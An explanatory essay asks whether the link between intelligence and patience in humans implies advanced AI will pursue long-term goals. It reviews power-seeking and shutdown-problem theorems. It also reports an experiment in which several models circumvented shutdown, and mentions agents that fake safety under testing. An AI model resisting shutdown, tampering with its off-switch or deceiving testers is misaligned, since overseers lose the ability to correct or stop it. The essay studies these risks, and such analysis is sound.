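# Does the link between ability and patience in humans show that advanced AI will have coherent long-term goals?

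## What is the argument from human patience to AI goals?

Delay discounting is the tendency of people and other animals to value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it. Psychologists and economists usually study it by asking someone to choose between sums of money at different dates, such as $50 today or $80 in two months. From a series of these choices, they work out the person's discount rate, which is how fast a reward loses value for that person as the delay grows. Someone with a low discount rate values later rewards nearly as much as sooner ones, and is patient in the technical sense.

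People differ in patience, and the differences go along with differences in cognitive ability, meaning what intelligence tests measure. On average, people who score higher are more willing to wait for the larger reward. The link is modest, but it invites a thought about artificial intelligence (AI). AI systems are growing more capable too. ("Capability" is the better word for machines, since their test results and a person's intelligence score do not measure the same thing.) If abler people look further ahead, perhaps abler machines will as well, and perhaps the most advanced of them will hold on to aims that reach years or decades into the future. Set out in steps, the inference runs:

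1. People with greater cognitive ability tend to be more patient.
2. Patience reflects far-sighted and consistent aims.
3. What holds across people holds across minds in general, artificial ones included.
4. So more capable AI systems will have coherent, long-horizon goals.

The link between test scores and waiting is a finding, but the claim about aims is an interpretation, and it is open to doubt even for a single choice. Three students might all turn down $50 today for $80 in sixty days. One is saving for medical school, another knows that 60 percent in two months is more than any bank pays, and the third has enough money that she doesn't need the $50 now. All three would look equally patient on a questionnaire, though only the first has a long-term aim.

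The argument depends most on the step from people to minds in general. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), a philosophical paper on the motives of advanced AI, gives reason to doubt this step because human minds form a "small and fairly tight cluster" in the space of possible minds. Even the brains of the political theorist Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill, who seem very different, would be hard to tell apart side by side. A trait that rises with intelligence among humans may therefore depend on something that all humans share. Bostrom concludes that we cannot assume a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, would have the values that people associate with wisdom, such as scientific curiosity or indifference to possessions. Patience is not among his examples, but a footnote allows for a superintelligence with "a very high discount rate", which would decline to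 develop a technology because the payoff comes too late.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. It leaves open whether the capable systems people build will mostly be patient. Bostrom also suggests that if engineers made a digital mind by copying a particular human brain in detail, the copy might keep the original's motives, although the copying or later enhancement could corrupt them. The generalisation from humans to AI is therefore most likely to hold for machines that derive much of their make-up from human minds.

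A defender of the inference can also draw a weaker conclusion, that more capable AI systems are somewhat more likely to have long-horizon goals. A few impatient superintelligences, real or hypothetical, would not refute this claim, and the human data would need to provide only weak evidence for it. This is the version worth testing, because even a very strong correlation among people could not establish what goals every advanced AI will have.

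### Exponential and hyperbolic discounting

The standard formula in economics is exponential. A reward of size A that arrives after t days has the present value

V = A × γ^t

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Each further day of delay multiplies the value by the same γ. Callender (2021) gives the name "Standard Model" to a picture that economists, psychologists and philosophers widely share, on which a person is rational about time only in so far as he or she discounts exponentially.

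Psychologists more often fit their data with a hyperbolic formula:

V = A / (1 + kt)

Here k is the discount rate, and a larger k means less patience. The share of value that a reward loses with each day of delay is k/(1 + kt) at delay t, so it falls as the delay grows instead of staying constant. For someone with k = 0.02 per day, it starts at 2 percent a day and falls to about 0.24 percent a day at a delay of one year. Cheung (2024) describes this pattern as diminishing impatience, meaning that the chooser is more impatient about the near future than about the far future.

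Diminishing impatience can reverse a preference. Suppose a woman with k = 0.02 chooses between $50 now and $80 in 60 days. She takes the $50, because the $80 is worth only 80/(1 + 0.02 × 60), or 36.4, to her. If both dates are a year later, the $50 is worth 50/8.3, or 6.0, and the $80 is worth 80/9.5, or 8.4, so she prefers to wait for the $80, even though the rewards and the 60-day gap between them are the same. As the dates approach, she will change her mind 50 days before the $50 is due, when each reward is worth exactly 25 to her.

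With exponential discounting this cannot happen. If the $50 is d days away and the $80 is d + 60 days away, the value of the $80 divided by the value of the $50 is

(80 × γ^(d+60)) / (50 × γ^d) = 1.6 × γ^60

and d has dropped out. Whoever prefers the $50 at one distance prefers it at every distance. A discount factor of 0.98695 per day gives the $80 the same starting value as in the hyperbolic case, which makes the two formulas easy to compare:

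| Discounting | Dates | Value of $50 | Value of $80 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.02 | today or day 60 | 50.0 | 36.4 | $50 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.02 | day 365 or day 425 | 6.0 | 8.4 | $80 |
| Exponential, γ = 0.98695 | today or day 60 | 50.0 | 36.4 | $50 |
| Exponential, γ = 0.98695 | day 365 or day 425 | 0.41 | 0.30 | $50 |

A person is time-consistent if, without new information, they keep the same ranking of two dated options as the dates approach. Cheung, citing a 1955 paper by the economist Robert Strotz, notes that any discounting other than exponential may break this rule. For example, a year ahead, the woman with k = 0.02 would pay a small fee to exchange a claim on the $50 for a claim on the $80. When fewer than 50 days remain, she would pay again to switch back. She would then hold her original claim and have paid two fees. This is a dynamic choice problem,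 which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) defines as a series of choices that serves a person's concerns badly even though each choice seems well suited to them.

### Four properties in place of one

Anyone who infers the pursuit of a distant goal from a willingness to wait for $80 treats patience, time consistency, the ability to finish long tasks, and having long-horizon goals as the same property. A long-horizon goal is an aim about the far future that a person or system keeps and acts on across situations. A person or system can have any one of these properties without the other three.

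A patient man might save a third of every wage and have a discount rate, k, of 0.001 per day, which means he would wait 60 days for any sum above $53 rather than take $50 now. He might still have no idea what the money is for, no plan for his life, and a habit of dropping whatever he starts. His preferences would also be inconsistent over time. Offered $50 now or $52 in 60 days, he would take the $50, because the later $52 is worth only $49.06 to him now. If both dates were two years later, he would prefer the $52, because it would be worth $29.05 to him now and the $50 would be worth $28.90.

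An agent can be time-consistent but impatient if its discount factor is small. With γ = 0.5 per day, an agent values $80 tomorrow at $40, so it takes $50 today instead. It would make the same choice if both dates were a year later, so nobody could drain its money by offering it trades back and forth. But it values a reward a month away at less than a billionth of its face value, so it would give up almost nothing today for a project that pays off only then.

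The ability to finish long tasks depends on skill and persistence. A translator who spends her weekly pay every weekend and has no plans beyond the last page may still finish a six-hundred-page novel. Researchers measure an AI system's task horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the system completes at a stated success rate. This does not measure how far ahead the system plans. It may take minutes to finish a job that would take a person a day, and then stop.

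In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman draw a related distinction based on how the result can be judged. A software developer or an architect has short-term goals, because the program or design can be judged on its own merits once it exists. The head of a company or a country sets long-term goals, because nobody can assess the strategy with confidence until someone has put it into practice. By this test, a job that takes months can still serve a short-term goal. Planning ahead within a task also doesn't make an agent care about anything beyond it. Barak and Edelman mention AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by reinforcement learning (training by reward) and that may sacrifice a queen to win later. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) argues that a person who cares most about winning the timed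 chess game they are playing should not spend the time gathering resources to invest in better chess-playing.

Finally, a person can have a long-term goal and still score as impatient on a discounting questionnaire. For example, a woman might want the bare hills around her village to be forest again in two hundred years, and have planted oaks every autumn for decades. She might also take the sooner $50 over the later $80, break her resolutions about money, and never have finished a grant application.

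Someone with a distant goal has a reason to save, wait and keep to a plan, so an observer who knew of the goal could often predict the waiting. But the argument has to infer the goal from the waiting, which is a much weaker inference because people wait for many other reasons, such as a good rate of return, a full bank account or habit.

### The usual reasons for expecting AI with goals

People who expect advanced AI to pursue goals mostly argue on grounds other than human patience. Grace, writing for the research project AI Impacts, set out what she took to be the basic case for existential risk from superhuman AI, then looked for weaknesses in it. The case begins with the claim that any given superhuman system is likely to be goal-directed, and she lists three reasons people give for this claim.

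The first is economic. Goal-directed machines are valuable because their owners can give them an objective and leave the strategy to them. The second is that machine-learning training may produce goal-directed systems even when developers don't intend it. The third comes from coherence arguments, according to which a system that is somewhat goal-directed will tend to become more so over time. An agent whose preferences conflict ends up worse off by its own standards, as the woman with k = 0.02 did when she lost two fees, so it has a reason to remove the conflict.

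All three of Grace's reasons concern machines: who wants them, how developers train them, and what a reasoning system would do about its own inconsistencies. None of them depends on the correlation between ability and patience in people, so the economic, training and coherence arguments would be just as strong if that correlation turned out to be an accident of biology or schooling.

Those arguments give no reason to expect goals that reach far into the future, and Grace counts this among the holes. She observes that people seem to discount the future heavily in their ordinary decisions. They plan some years ahead but seldom a century, so customers might pay developers little extra for machines with goals that reach that far. She finds it unclear whether training for fairly short-term goals naturally produces systems with very long-term ones, "though it might". Buyers might also be content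 with what she calls weak pseudo-agents, which make some result much more likely without looking for new ways to achieve it. She imagines a machine that keeps a house tidy using a huge stock of if-then rules, and sees no pressure on it to become more coherent.

Coherence arguments also give an agent no reason to be patient, only a reason to be consistent over time. A hyperbolic discounter has reason to change how it discounts, since its later choices will undo its present plans. An exponential discounter with γ = 0.5 has no such reason, because its choices are already consistent over time. To become more patient, it would have to give up near-term rewards, which are nearly all it cares about.

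Grace doubts that even fixing inconsistencies reliably makes preferences more coherent. She imagines a creature that prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it lowers the value of oranges to be consistent. Its preferences still form a circle, because it prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears, and pears to apples. She thinks changes like this are probably rarer than real improvements, but she does not claim to know.

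The argument from human patience may be appealing because, if it worked, it would fill the gap about distant goals. It offers a reason to think that capable systems will look far ahead, and its first premise has data behind it, unlike much speculation about superintelligence.

### Who makes the inference?

Apparently, no prominent writer has published a step-by-step argument from the data on human patience to the goals of AI. The inference is easier to find as an intuition than as a defended position. Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a machine-learning researcher, does say that most work on misaligned AI makes the broader assumption that smarter systems will be more coherent, and doubts that this is true even of humans.

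One can also predict patient AI without using human data. IAI's *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* argues that an AI could be patient because decades might seem inconsequential to a system with no natural lifespan. But the article assumes that the system is already "driven by long-term goals" and explains only how it could wait.

*Solace*, an essay on the website LifeArchitect, openly makes the same kind of inference about kindness. It claims that exceptionally gifted children, with IQs in the 99.99th percentile, often show a deep concern for justice and for other people. It adds that similar traits have begun to appear in large language models since 2022, and concludes that intelligence guides moral growth in both humans and machines. With patience in place of kindness, this would be nearly the same as the four-step argument about long-horizon goals.

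If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the dangers of superintelligence, rejects the argument about kindness. Its page *Humans tend to get kinder as they get smarter or wiser* calls the pattern among people "a contingent fact about us". An AI whose only goal was to make tiny titanium cubes would get better at making them as it grew smarter. It would not exchange cubes for friendship or justice, because that would not yield more cubes.

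That reply applies only partly to patience. A cube-maker has no use for kindness as such, but it may gain a lot by waiting if a year spent building a factory produces more cubes than a year spent at the workbench. Patience serves almost any goal that extends past the present, and in this respect the argument about patience is better than the argument about kindness. But a system that cares only about the cubes it can make today gains nothing by waiting, however intelligent it is.

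Barak and Edelman come closest to a published argument from human ability data to AI and long horizons, but they reach the opposite conclusion. They reproduce cognitive scores from Swedish army entrance examinations, sorted by the men's later occupations. Doctors score about 1.2 standard deviations above average and economists about 1. Mayors score 0.6, members of parliament 0.7, and chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees 0.85, even though these executives earn about three times as much as doctors. Barak and Edelman read this as a sign that jobs with long horizons reward raw cognitive skill less than technical jobs do. They argue that the world is so chaotic that, beyond some distance into the future, even a very sophisticated forecaster does no better than simple rules of thumb. They expect AI to have its main advantage in engineering and similar work, and a smaller one in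 running companies.

The Swedish figures are weak evidence for such a large claim. They show how the men in each job scored, not what extra ability would have done for them. Among the chief executives, scores rise with the size of the firm, from 0.4 in the smallest to 0.85 in the largest. The figures also concern where ability is useful, so they have no bearing on whether an able agent wants anything in the distant future.

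## Why would it matter whether an AI system is patient?

The discount factor determines which plans are worth making. Suppose an agent can pay 1 unit now to receive 0.05 units at every later step, without end. To an exponential discounter, those returns are worth

0.05 × (γ + γ² + γ³ + …) = 0.05 × γ / (1 − γ)

The plan pays only if this is more than 1, which requires γ to exceed 20/21, or about 0.952.

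| γ | Present value of the returns | Net gain from paying 1 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | −0.95 | decline |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | −0.55 | decline |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | −0.05 | decline |
| 0.96 | 1.20 | +0.20 | invest |
| 0.99 | 4.95 | +3.95 | invest |

Agents with γ of 0.95 and 0.96 would make the same choice in most situations, but only the second would ever make this investment. The choice also depends on how much time the agent expects to have. With γ = 0.96, the discounted returns take 44 steps to add up to more than 1, so an agent that expects to stop after 40 should keep its unit. Even an agent that does not discount at all should decline if fewer than 20 steps remain.

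How patient a given discount factor γ makes an agent depends on how long each time step lasts. At γ = 0.96, a reward loses half its weight in about 17 steps, which is 17 years for an agent that acts once a year and 17 seconds for one that acts once a second. The faster agent would need a γ of about 0.99999998 for a reward a year away to keep half its weight.

Many of the actions people worry about from advanced AI, such as gathering computing power or disabling an off-switch, take effort at first and benefit the system only later, if at all. A very impatient system could still do harm, but it would have little reason to prepare to do so.

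### Keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known attempt to make this worry precise. It uses Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions, and a reward function gives each state a number. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns the largest possible discounted total reward. Turner and colleagues ask which actions are optimal under most reward functions.

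A small example shows how patience can affect whether a robot switches itself off. The robot can switch itself off for good or roll into a corridor that leads to two rooms, and it can stay in either room for ever. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four states (off, corridor, first room, second room). If γ = 0, only the next state counts, so the robot compares "off" with the corridor and switches itself off in 12 of the 24 cases. If γ is above 2/3, the robot chooses according to the final state's reward. It then switches itself off only when "off" has a higher reward than both rooms, which happens in 8 cases. With nine rooms instead of two, a sufficiently patient robot would switch itself off in only one case in ten.

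Patience does not have the same effect on every robot. If the rewards are 4 for the corridor, 3 for "off", and 1 and 2 for the rooms, an impatient robot enters the corridor and a patient one switches itself off.

Turner and colleagues prove general versions of this. They too count the ways of shuffling a set of rewards among the states, and they say that "most" reward functions favour one action over another if at least as many shuffles favour it as favour its rival. They define the agent's power in a state s as

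POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the highest discounted total reward the agent can get starting from s, R(s) is the reward for starting in s, and the average is over a range of reward functions. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2. If the agent can either stay where it is or move to one other state and remain there, its current state has a power of 2/3, because the better of two random draws averages 2/3.

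One of Turner and colleagues' results about keeping options open holds at every γ, but only if the part of the world with more options contains an exact copy of the part with fewer. The corridor breaks that symmetry. Their result about shutdown applies to many more environments, but it assumes γ = 1, where only the average reward over the long run counts. In Pac-Man, for instance, most reward functions make it optimal for such an agent to avoid dying immediately, even though most of those functions look nothing like the game's own score. For γ close to 1, they only conjecture that optimal policies tend to gather resources at the expense of other agents.

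They also note that learned policies are rarely optimal and that in real tasks the agent usually can't observe everything. They expect their main conclusions to hold in these cases, but they have not proved it.

The counting raises a more serious problem. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) imagines a person choosing between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. Swapping the values this person gives the two outcomes would turn a decent person into a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to the options increases the number of ways to shuffle the values so that a crime ranks highest, but it hardly raises the chance that this person will commit one, because people do not get their values by a random shuffle. Thorstad argues that the same is true of an agent that can learn values and has had reasonable, if imperfect, training.

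Thorstad also shows that the same counting can easily give the opposite result if the single "off" state is replaced with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it only counts sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the agent does best by entering it under most shuffles. So either designers could make agents harmless by offering them a Dreamland, or the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will do.

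Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar extended the approach to trained agents in 2023. They assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that would have produced the best behaviour in training, and they show that if γ is high enough, most of these functions can favour avoiding shutdown in a new situation. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Thorstad objects to the assumption of equal likelihood. Someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes will probably not steal an unattended albino snake either, even if they have never seen one. Current AI systems also generalise from what they have learned, so training constrains what they do in new situations.

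These are good objections to using the theorems to predict how a trained system will behave, but they do not show that trained systems will accept shutdown, which depends on what the systems have learned to value. The theorems still help explain why patience matters once an agent has a goal, because a patient agent gives more weight to everything it could do after the next step.

A system can also resist shutdown without looking far ahead. Thorstad discusses an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen AI models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three of the models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) circumvented the shutdown between 88 and 95 percent of the time. Since their instructions were to finish the list, the short-term goal of finishing it would explain this. Researchers at Google DeepMind later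 found that three leading models stopped resisting altogether when the instructions explained how to comply.

### Paying to stay switched on

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, takes a different route, which does not depend on counting reward functions. The problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proves three theorems about agents that already have preferences. (An agent "prefers" something here if it acts as though it does.)

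By the first theorem, an agent that would rather the button stayed unpressed will try to prevent the pressing, and an agent that would rather someone pressed it will try to bring that about. The conditions look harmless:

- The agent's preference between two options does not depend on what else is available.
- Its preferences are transitive, so if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- It thinks at least one step ahead.
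- It prefers a higher chance of the outcome it likes better.
- It does not care about shifts of probability between outcomes that it values equally.
- It has no objection to tampering with the button as such.

The second theorem gives a reason to expect useful agents to care about the button. It adds a condition called Completeness, which means that of any two options, the agent either prefers one or values them exactly equally. For example, suppose an agent looks for facts and may have a short or a long run before it shuts down. In either run it can find between 0 and 5 facts, and it prefers more to fewer. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. Under the theorem's conditions, the agent can be indifferent in at most 6 of these pairs. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one length of run to the other, so it has a reason to influence the button.

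The third theorem is about patience. Tampering with a button takes time and effort, so one might hope that an agent would not bother. Thornley shows why this hope is weak by considering a fact-finder that would rather find 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, which is a low standard of patience for a useful agent. The reasoning goes as follows:

1. The agent prefers finding 0 facts, then 101, then shutting down, to finding 50, then 0, then shutting down.
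2. It is indifferent between finding 50, then 0, then shutting down, and finding 50 and shutting down straight afterwards, because a step without facts adds nothing.
3. So it prefers finding 0, then 101, then shutting down, to finding 50 and shutting down straight afterwards.

The agent will therefore give up all 50 facts at the first step if that prevents a shutdown at the second. An exponential discounter values the 101 later facts at 101 × γ now, so it would give up as many as 50 facts at γ = 0.5, 90 at γ = 0.9 and 99 at γ = 0.99.

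The number of facts the agent would give up to stay on rises much faster as γ increases if the agent expects to keep working. Suppose staying on would bring it one fact at every later step. By the same sum as in the investment example, those later facts are worth γ/(1 − γ) facts now, which is 1 at γ = 0.5, 19 at γ = 0.95 and 99 at γ = 0.99.

Thornley's proof does not rely on any particular discounting formula. It assumes Completeness, transitivity and that preferences between two options do not depend on what other options are available. It also assumes that the agent is indifferent between two histories if it does equally well at each step of both and the shutdown comes at the same time. If such an agent is willing to give up something now for more later, it will also give up something now to influence a later shutdown, and it will give up more the more patient it is. If it expects to do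 badly by its own standards, it may try to cause the shutdown rather than prevent it.

Thorstad objects that this leaves out what an agent can learn from a request to shut down. A dog that wants to eat something foul off the pavement may still drop it when told to. Likewise, an agent that cares about people's wishes might take an urgent request as a sign that carrying on would lead to disaster, and so prefer to stop. This is a fair point about agents that care that much, but Thornley wants a shutdown button because developers may fail to give an agent the right values, and a button that works only if the agent respects people's wishes gives less protection against that failure. Thorstad replies that an agent can fall well short of doing everything people want and still take an emphatic warning of catastrophe seriously. The theorem cannot settle this disagreement, which is about how badly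 training is likely to go wrong.

### Which condition could a designer drop?

An agent that doesn't try to influence whether the shutdown button is pressed must violate at least one of the conditions. Thornley examines each condition to see whether an agent could violate it and still be useful, but finds no clear candidate.

Developers could try to keep an agent from tampering with its shutdown button by limiting its patience, for example by training it on rewards that shrink with delay. But an agent with no patience at all would seem to be "flailing wildly", and each increase in patience that makes it more useful also makes it willing to give up more to control the button. The method works only if tampering would always require the agent to give up more than it is willing to.

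Another idea is to train the agent to dislike tampering. Developers can penalise an agent for blocking someone's way to the button, but the agent might learn to avoid only that tactic and still use misleading arguments or build a decoy button. The aversion might also be too weak to outweigh an unusually good opportunity. Patience makes both problems worse, because a patient agent will give up more in the short term to find a method that the training missed.

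Thornley has focused mostly on dropping Completeness, first in work under way in 2024 and then in a 2025 follow-up. The agent would have preferences only between histories of the same length. It would prefer 5 facts to 4 whether the run was short or long, but would have no preference between any short run and any long one. The third step of the fact-finder's reasoning then fails, because it depends on a preference between histories of different lengths. Such an agent could be very patient within a run and still see no advantage in making the run longer.

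Carissa Cullen and colleagues have trained simple agents of this kind to collect coins on a grid, and the agents perform nearly optimally for each length of run. Thorstad points out that such agents can miss rewards that they would need a longer run to collect. Suppose a run lasts two steps, but pressing a button adds three more, which is enough time to reach a second coin. An ordinary agent learns to press the button and collects both coins, but an agent that is neutral about length presses it only about half the time. Its losses grow without limit as the second coin becomes more valuable. People often want a machine to keep running so that it can finish something worthwhile, and neutrality about length would sometimes interfere with that.

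### A rule against long-term planners

*Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a policy article in *Science* by Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), proposes a legal response to long-term planning agents. It defines such an agent as any algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer one plan to another when it expects that plan to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. Jakub Kraus quoted this definition when he interviewed Michael Cohen for the Center for AI Policy podcast.

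Cohen and colleagues single out these agents because of their incentives. If developers train an advanced system to maximise its reward and may later withhold that reward, the system has a strong incentive to remove people from the process if it can. A longer horizon strengthens this incentive because there is more future reward to protect. They also argue that testing is unlikely to reveal the danger. Kraus said in the interview that testers can't give an agent a real opportunity to escape, because it might succeed. Cohen replied that a fake opportunity would work only until an agent recognised the test, because it would then have reason to pretend to be safe.

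They propose to forbid developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and to strictly control the resources needed to build them. Cohen accepts that some agents of this kind could be harmless or even "magnificent", but says that nobody yet knows how to make them so. As one alternative, Cohen has designed an agent that operates in a sealed room and pursues only the reward it receives before the door opens.

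The proposed ban applies only to systems that are both highly capable and built for long-term goals. Capability and patience are also separate in the mathematics. In Turner and colleagues' model, an optimal policy is as good as possible at earning reward whatever the value of γ, so the robot with γ = 0 acts optimally for that value even though it looks only one step ahead. Thornley likewise takes an agent's patience as given and works out what follows from it. Thornley's claim that useful agents need some patience gives developers a reason to build it in, but it does not show that patience would grow with capability if they did not. The theorems would hold whether or not more capable systems are in fact more patient, which is an empirical question.

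## How strong is the link between ability and patience in people?

The usual estimate of the correlation between ability and patience in people is 0.23. It comes from *Delay discounting and intelligence* (Shamosh and Gray, 2008), a meta-analysis that pooled 26 estimates from 24 earlier studies. The weighted mean correlation between intelligence and discounting was −0.23, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relation. The sign is negative because people with higher scores tended to discount less, which means they were more patient.

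The result did not depend on how researchers measured discounting, how they presented the choices, or which type of intelligence they tested. Shamosh and Gray also found no evidence of publication bias, the tendency of journals to favor positive results.

The link was weaker in studies that left payment partly to chance than in studies where the rewards were all imaginary or all real. In the studies that used chance, either each participant had only a chance of receiving the money, or the experimenter picked one choice at random and paid out on that. This could make the choice partly about risk, because the payment might never come. The link was not weak when every reward was real, which counts against the idea that clever people only seem more patient because they give the more respectable answer when nothing is at stake.

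Keidel, Rramani and colleagues (2021) review the later literature in *Individual Differences in Intertemporal Choice* and note that the meta-analysis found a stronger link in newer studies and in samples that were older, better educated, more intelligent or better off. They advise caution about these patterns because the traits overlap and 24 studies are too few to separate their effects. Two large studies published since then found correlations of 0.17 to 0.28 and 0.27 to 0.31.

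### What does a correlation of 0.23 mean?

Squaring the correlation of 0.23 gives the share of the variation in patience that is linearly related to test scores, which is about 5 percent.

Suppose that both traits follow a bell curve and have what statisticians call a bivariate normal distribution, in which the relation is a straight line with the same scatter everywhere. If we pick two people at random, the chance that the abler one is also the more patient is

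1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

with the arcsine in radians. For r = 0.23 this is 57 percent, when a coin toss would give 50. The formula is not very sensitive to the exact correlation: it gives 54 percent for r = 0.12 and 60 percent for r = 0.31.

An IQ of 130 is two standard deviations above average, higher than about 98 percent of people. Someone with that IQ has an expected patience only 0.46 standard deviations above average, higher than about 68 percent of people. Nearly a third of people with an IQ of 130 would be less patient than the average person.

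This is still a respectable correlation for the field. Keidel and colleagues note that intelligence predicts discounting better than personality does. In one study of 5,888 people, for example, the correlation between patience and conscientiousness was only 0.09.

### Does the link hold among ordinary adults?

Many of the participants in the meta-analysis that found the 0.23 correlation were not typical adults. Yeh, Myerson and Green (2020) point out in *Delay discounting, cognitive ability, and personality* that more than half of its studies tested children. Only three avoided special groups such as drug users and psychiatric patients, and only one of those found a significant correlation.

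Yeh and colleagues then analysed data on 1,206 adults aged 22 to 37 from the Human Connectome Project, a brain-mapping study that had screened out people with a significant history of psychiatric illness or substance abuse. Each participant made imaginary choices between a smaller sum today and either $200 or $40,000 after a delay of one month to ten years. The first choice might be between $100 today and $200 in a month. Someone who took the $100 would next be offered $50 today, and someone who waited would be offered $150. After five such choices, the researchers could closely estimate what the delayed sum was worth to that person.

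The participants also took 11 cognitive tests, from which Yeh and colleagues calculated a general score, known as g, for what the tests have in common. The correlation between g and patience was 0.21 for the $200 and 0.25 for the $40,000. These results are close to the meta-analysis's, although Yeh and colleagues had good reason to doubt that the meta-analysis applied to healthy adults.

Yeh and colleagues put more weight on the differences between tests. Vocabulary correlated with patience at 0.25 and 0.27, while tests of mental flexibility, resistance to distraction and processing speed correlated with it at between 0 and 0.06. After they controlled for income and education, only four of the 11 tests still correlated with patience for both sums of money. Among the tests that initially correlated with patience, the mean correlation fell from 0.18 to 0.12. If family background raises both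 test scores and patience, these controls remove a distortion. But if ability helps people get more education, and education makes them more patient, the controls also remove part of ability's effect on patience.

Burks, Carpenter and colleagues (2009), in *Cognitive skills affect economic preferences, strategic behavior, and job attachment*, tested 1,066 trainee truck drivers at a large American company. The trainees chose between $80 on a later date and $45 to $75 on an earlier one, with dates up to 30 days away. In each group of 20 to 30 trainees, two received real money for one of their choices. Burks and colleagues estimated short-run and long-run patience separately, and found that they correlated with scores on a non-verbal IQ test at 0.14 and 0.13 respectively. Combining that test with a numeracy test and a planning game raised both correlations to about 0.20.

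*Are Risk Aversion and Impatience Related to Cognitive Ability?* (Dohmen, Falk and colleagues, working paper 2009, journal version 2010) is the best source that uses a nationally representative sample. Interviewers visited about 1,000 German adults at home, and 500 of them took part in the experiment on patience. They chose between €100 today and a larger sum in twelve months, with a one-in-seven chance of receiving the money. The interviewers measured ability with two 90-second tests: matching symbols to digits and naming as many animals as possible. Ability had a correlation of 0.12 with patience. People who scored one standard deviation higher would accept a return nearly 4 percentage points lower for waiting a year. The link remained significant after Dohmen and colleagues controlled for education, income and whether people could meet a sudden bill of €1,000.

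In *Association of cognition with temporal discounting in community based older persons*, Boyle, Yu and colleagues (2012) found a similar overall correlation, 0.115, among much older people. They asked 388 Chicago-area residents without dementia, whose average age was 83, to choose between $10 now and a larger sum in a month. When the larger sum was $13.50, 69 percent of the top quarter on cognitive tests chose to wait, compared with 43 percent of the bottom quarter. When it was $10.75, 23 percent of each group chose to wait.

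| Study | People | Measure of ability | Rewards | Correlation of ability with patience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shamosh and Gray | 24 studies, many of children | various | various | 0.23 |
| Yeh and colleagues | 1,206 healthy adults aged 22 to 37 | general score from 11 tests | imaginary | 0.21 and 0.25 |
| Burks and colleagues | 1,066 trainee truck drivers | general score from 3 tests | real for two people per group | 0.20 |
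| Dohmen and colleagues | 500 German adults | two 90-second tests | one-in-seven chance of payment | 0.12 |
| Boyle and colleagues | 388 older adults | 19 tests | choices about $10 to $30 | 0.115 |

The two studies that paid participants by chance found lower correlations than Yeh and colleagues' study, as we would expect from the meta-analysis. But the studies also differ in their tests, delays and participants, so payment may not be the reason.

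The largest survey covers far more of the world but measures ability less well. For *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*, Falk, Becker and colleagues (2018) surveyed 80,000 people in 76 countries, home to about 90 percent of the world's population. They measured patience with five hypothetical choices between money today and money in a year, plus a question about willingness to wait. They measured ability by asking people how far they agreed with the statement "I am good at math". People who rated themselves higher were more patient, although the strength of the relationship appeared to vary between countries. This is good evidence that the link is not confined to rich Western countries, but poor evidence of its size, because confidence in one's maths is not the same as skill, and people who want to make a good impression may overstate both their ability and their patience.

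*Genome-wide association study of delay discounting identifies 11 loci* (Thorpe, Cupertino and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger number, an estimated genetic correlation of 0.39 between patience and intelligence. The estimate for patience and years of education was 0.57. The study used DNA and questionnaire answers from 134,935 research participants of the genetic-testing company 23andMe. A genetic correlation measures how far the same genetic variants go along with both traits. It leaves out non-genetic influences, and the common variants in this study accounted for only about 10 percent of the differences in patience. The 0.39 is therefore not a better estimate of what the 0.23 measures. In an earlier study of 23,217 people, the same group had found genetic correlations of 0.63 with childhood IQ and 0.93 with education, so these estimates can change a good deal as samples grow.

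### How do unreliable measures affect the correlation?

A questionnaire about money measures a person's patience only roughly. People misread questions, change their minds or answer differently when they are tired. These errors obscure real differences in patience, so they usually make the correlation between patience and any other trait look smaller than it is.

Researchers can estimate the amount of blur by giving people the same questionnaire twice. Keidel and colleagues report that the two sets of answers typically correlate at 0.5 to 0.8, over gaps of up to a year. If the errors in the two measures are random and unrelated, then

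observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the ability test × reliability of the patience measure)

A long and careful ability test can realistically have a reliability of 0.9. With such a test, an observed correlation of 0.23 implies a true correlation of 0.27 if the patience measure has a reliability of 0.8, and 0.34 if it has a reliability of 0.5. The more able of two random people would then be the more patient one 59 to 61 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent at a correlation of 0.23.

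Measurement error may have lowered the German correlation more than most. The two short ability tests correlated with each other at only 0.41, so their average measures what they share with a reliability of about 0.58. If the patience measure has a reliability of 0.7, the observed 0.12 would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.19. This rough calculation suggests that the German figure and the meta-analysis are closer than they look.

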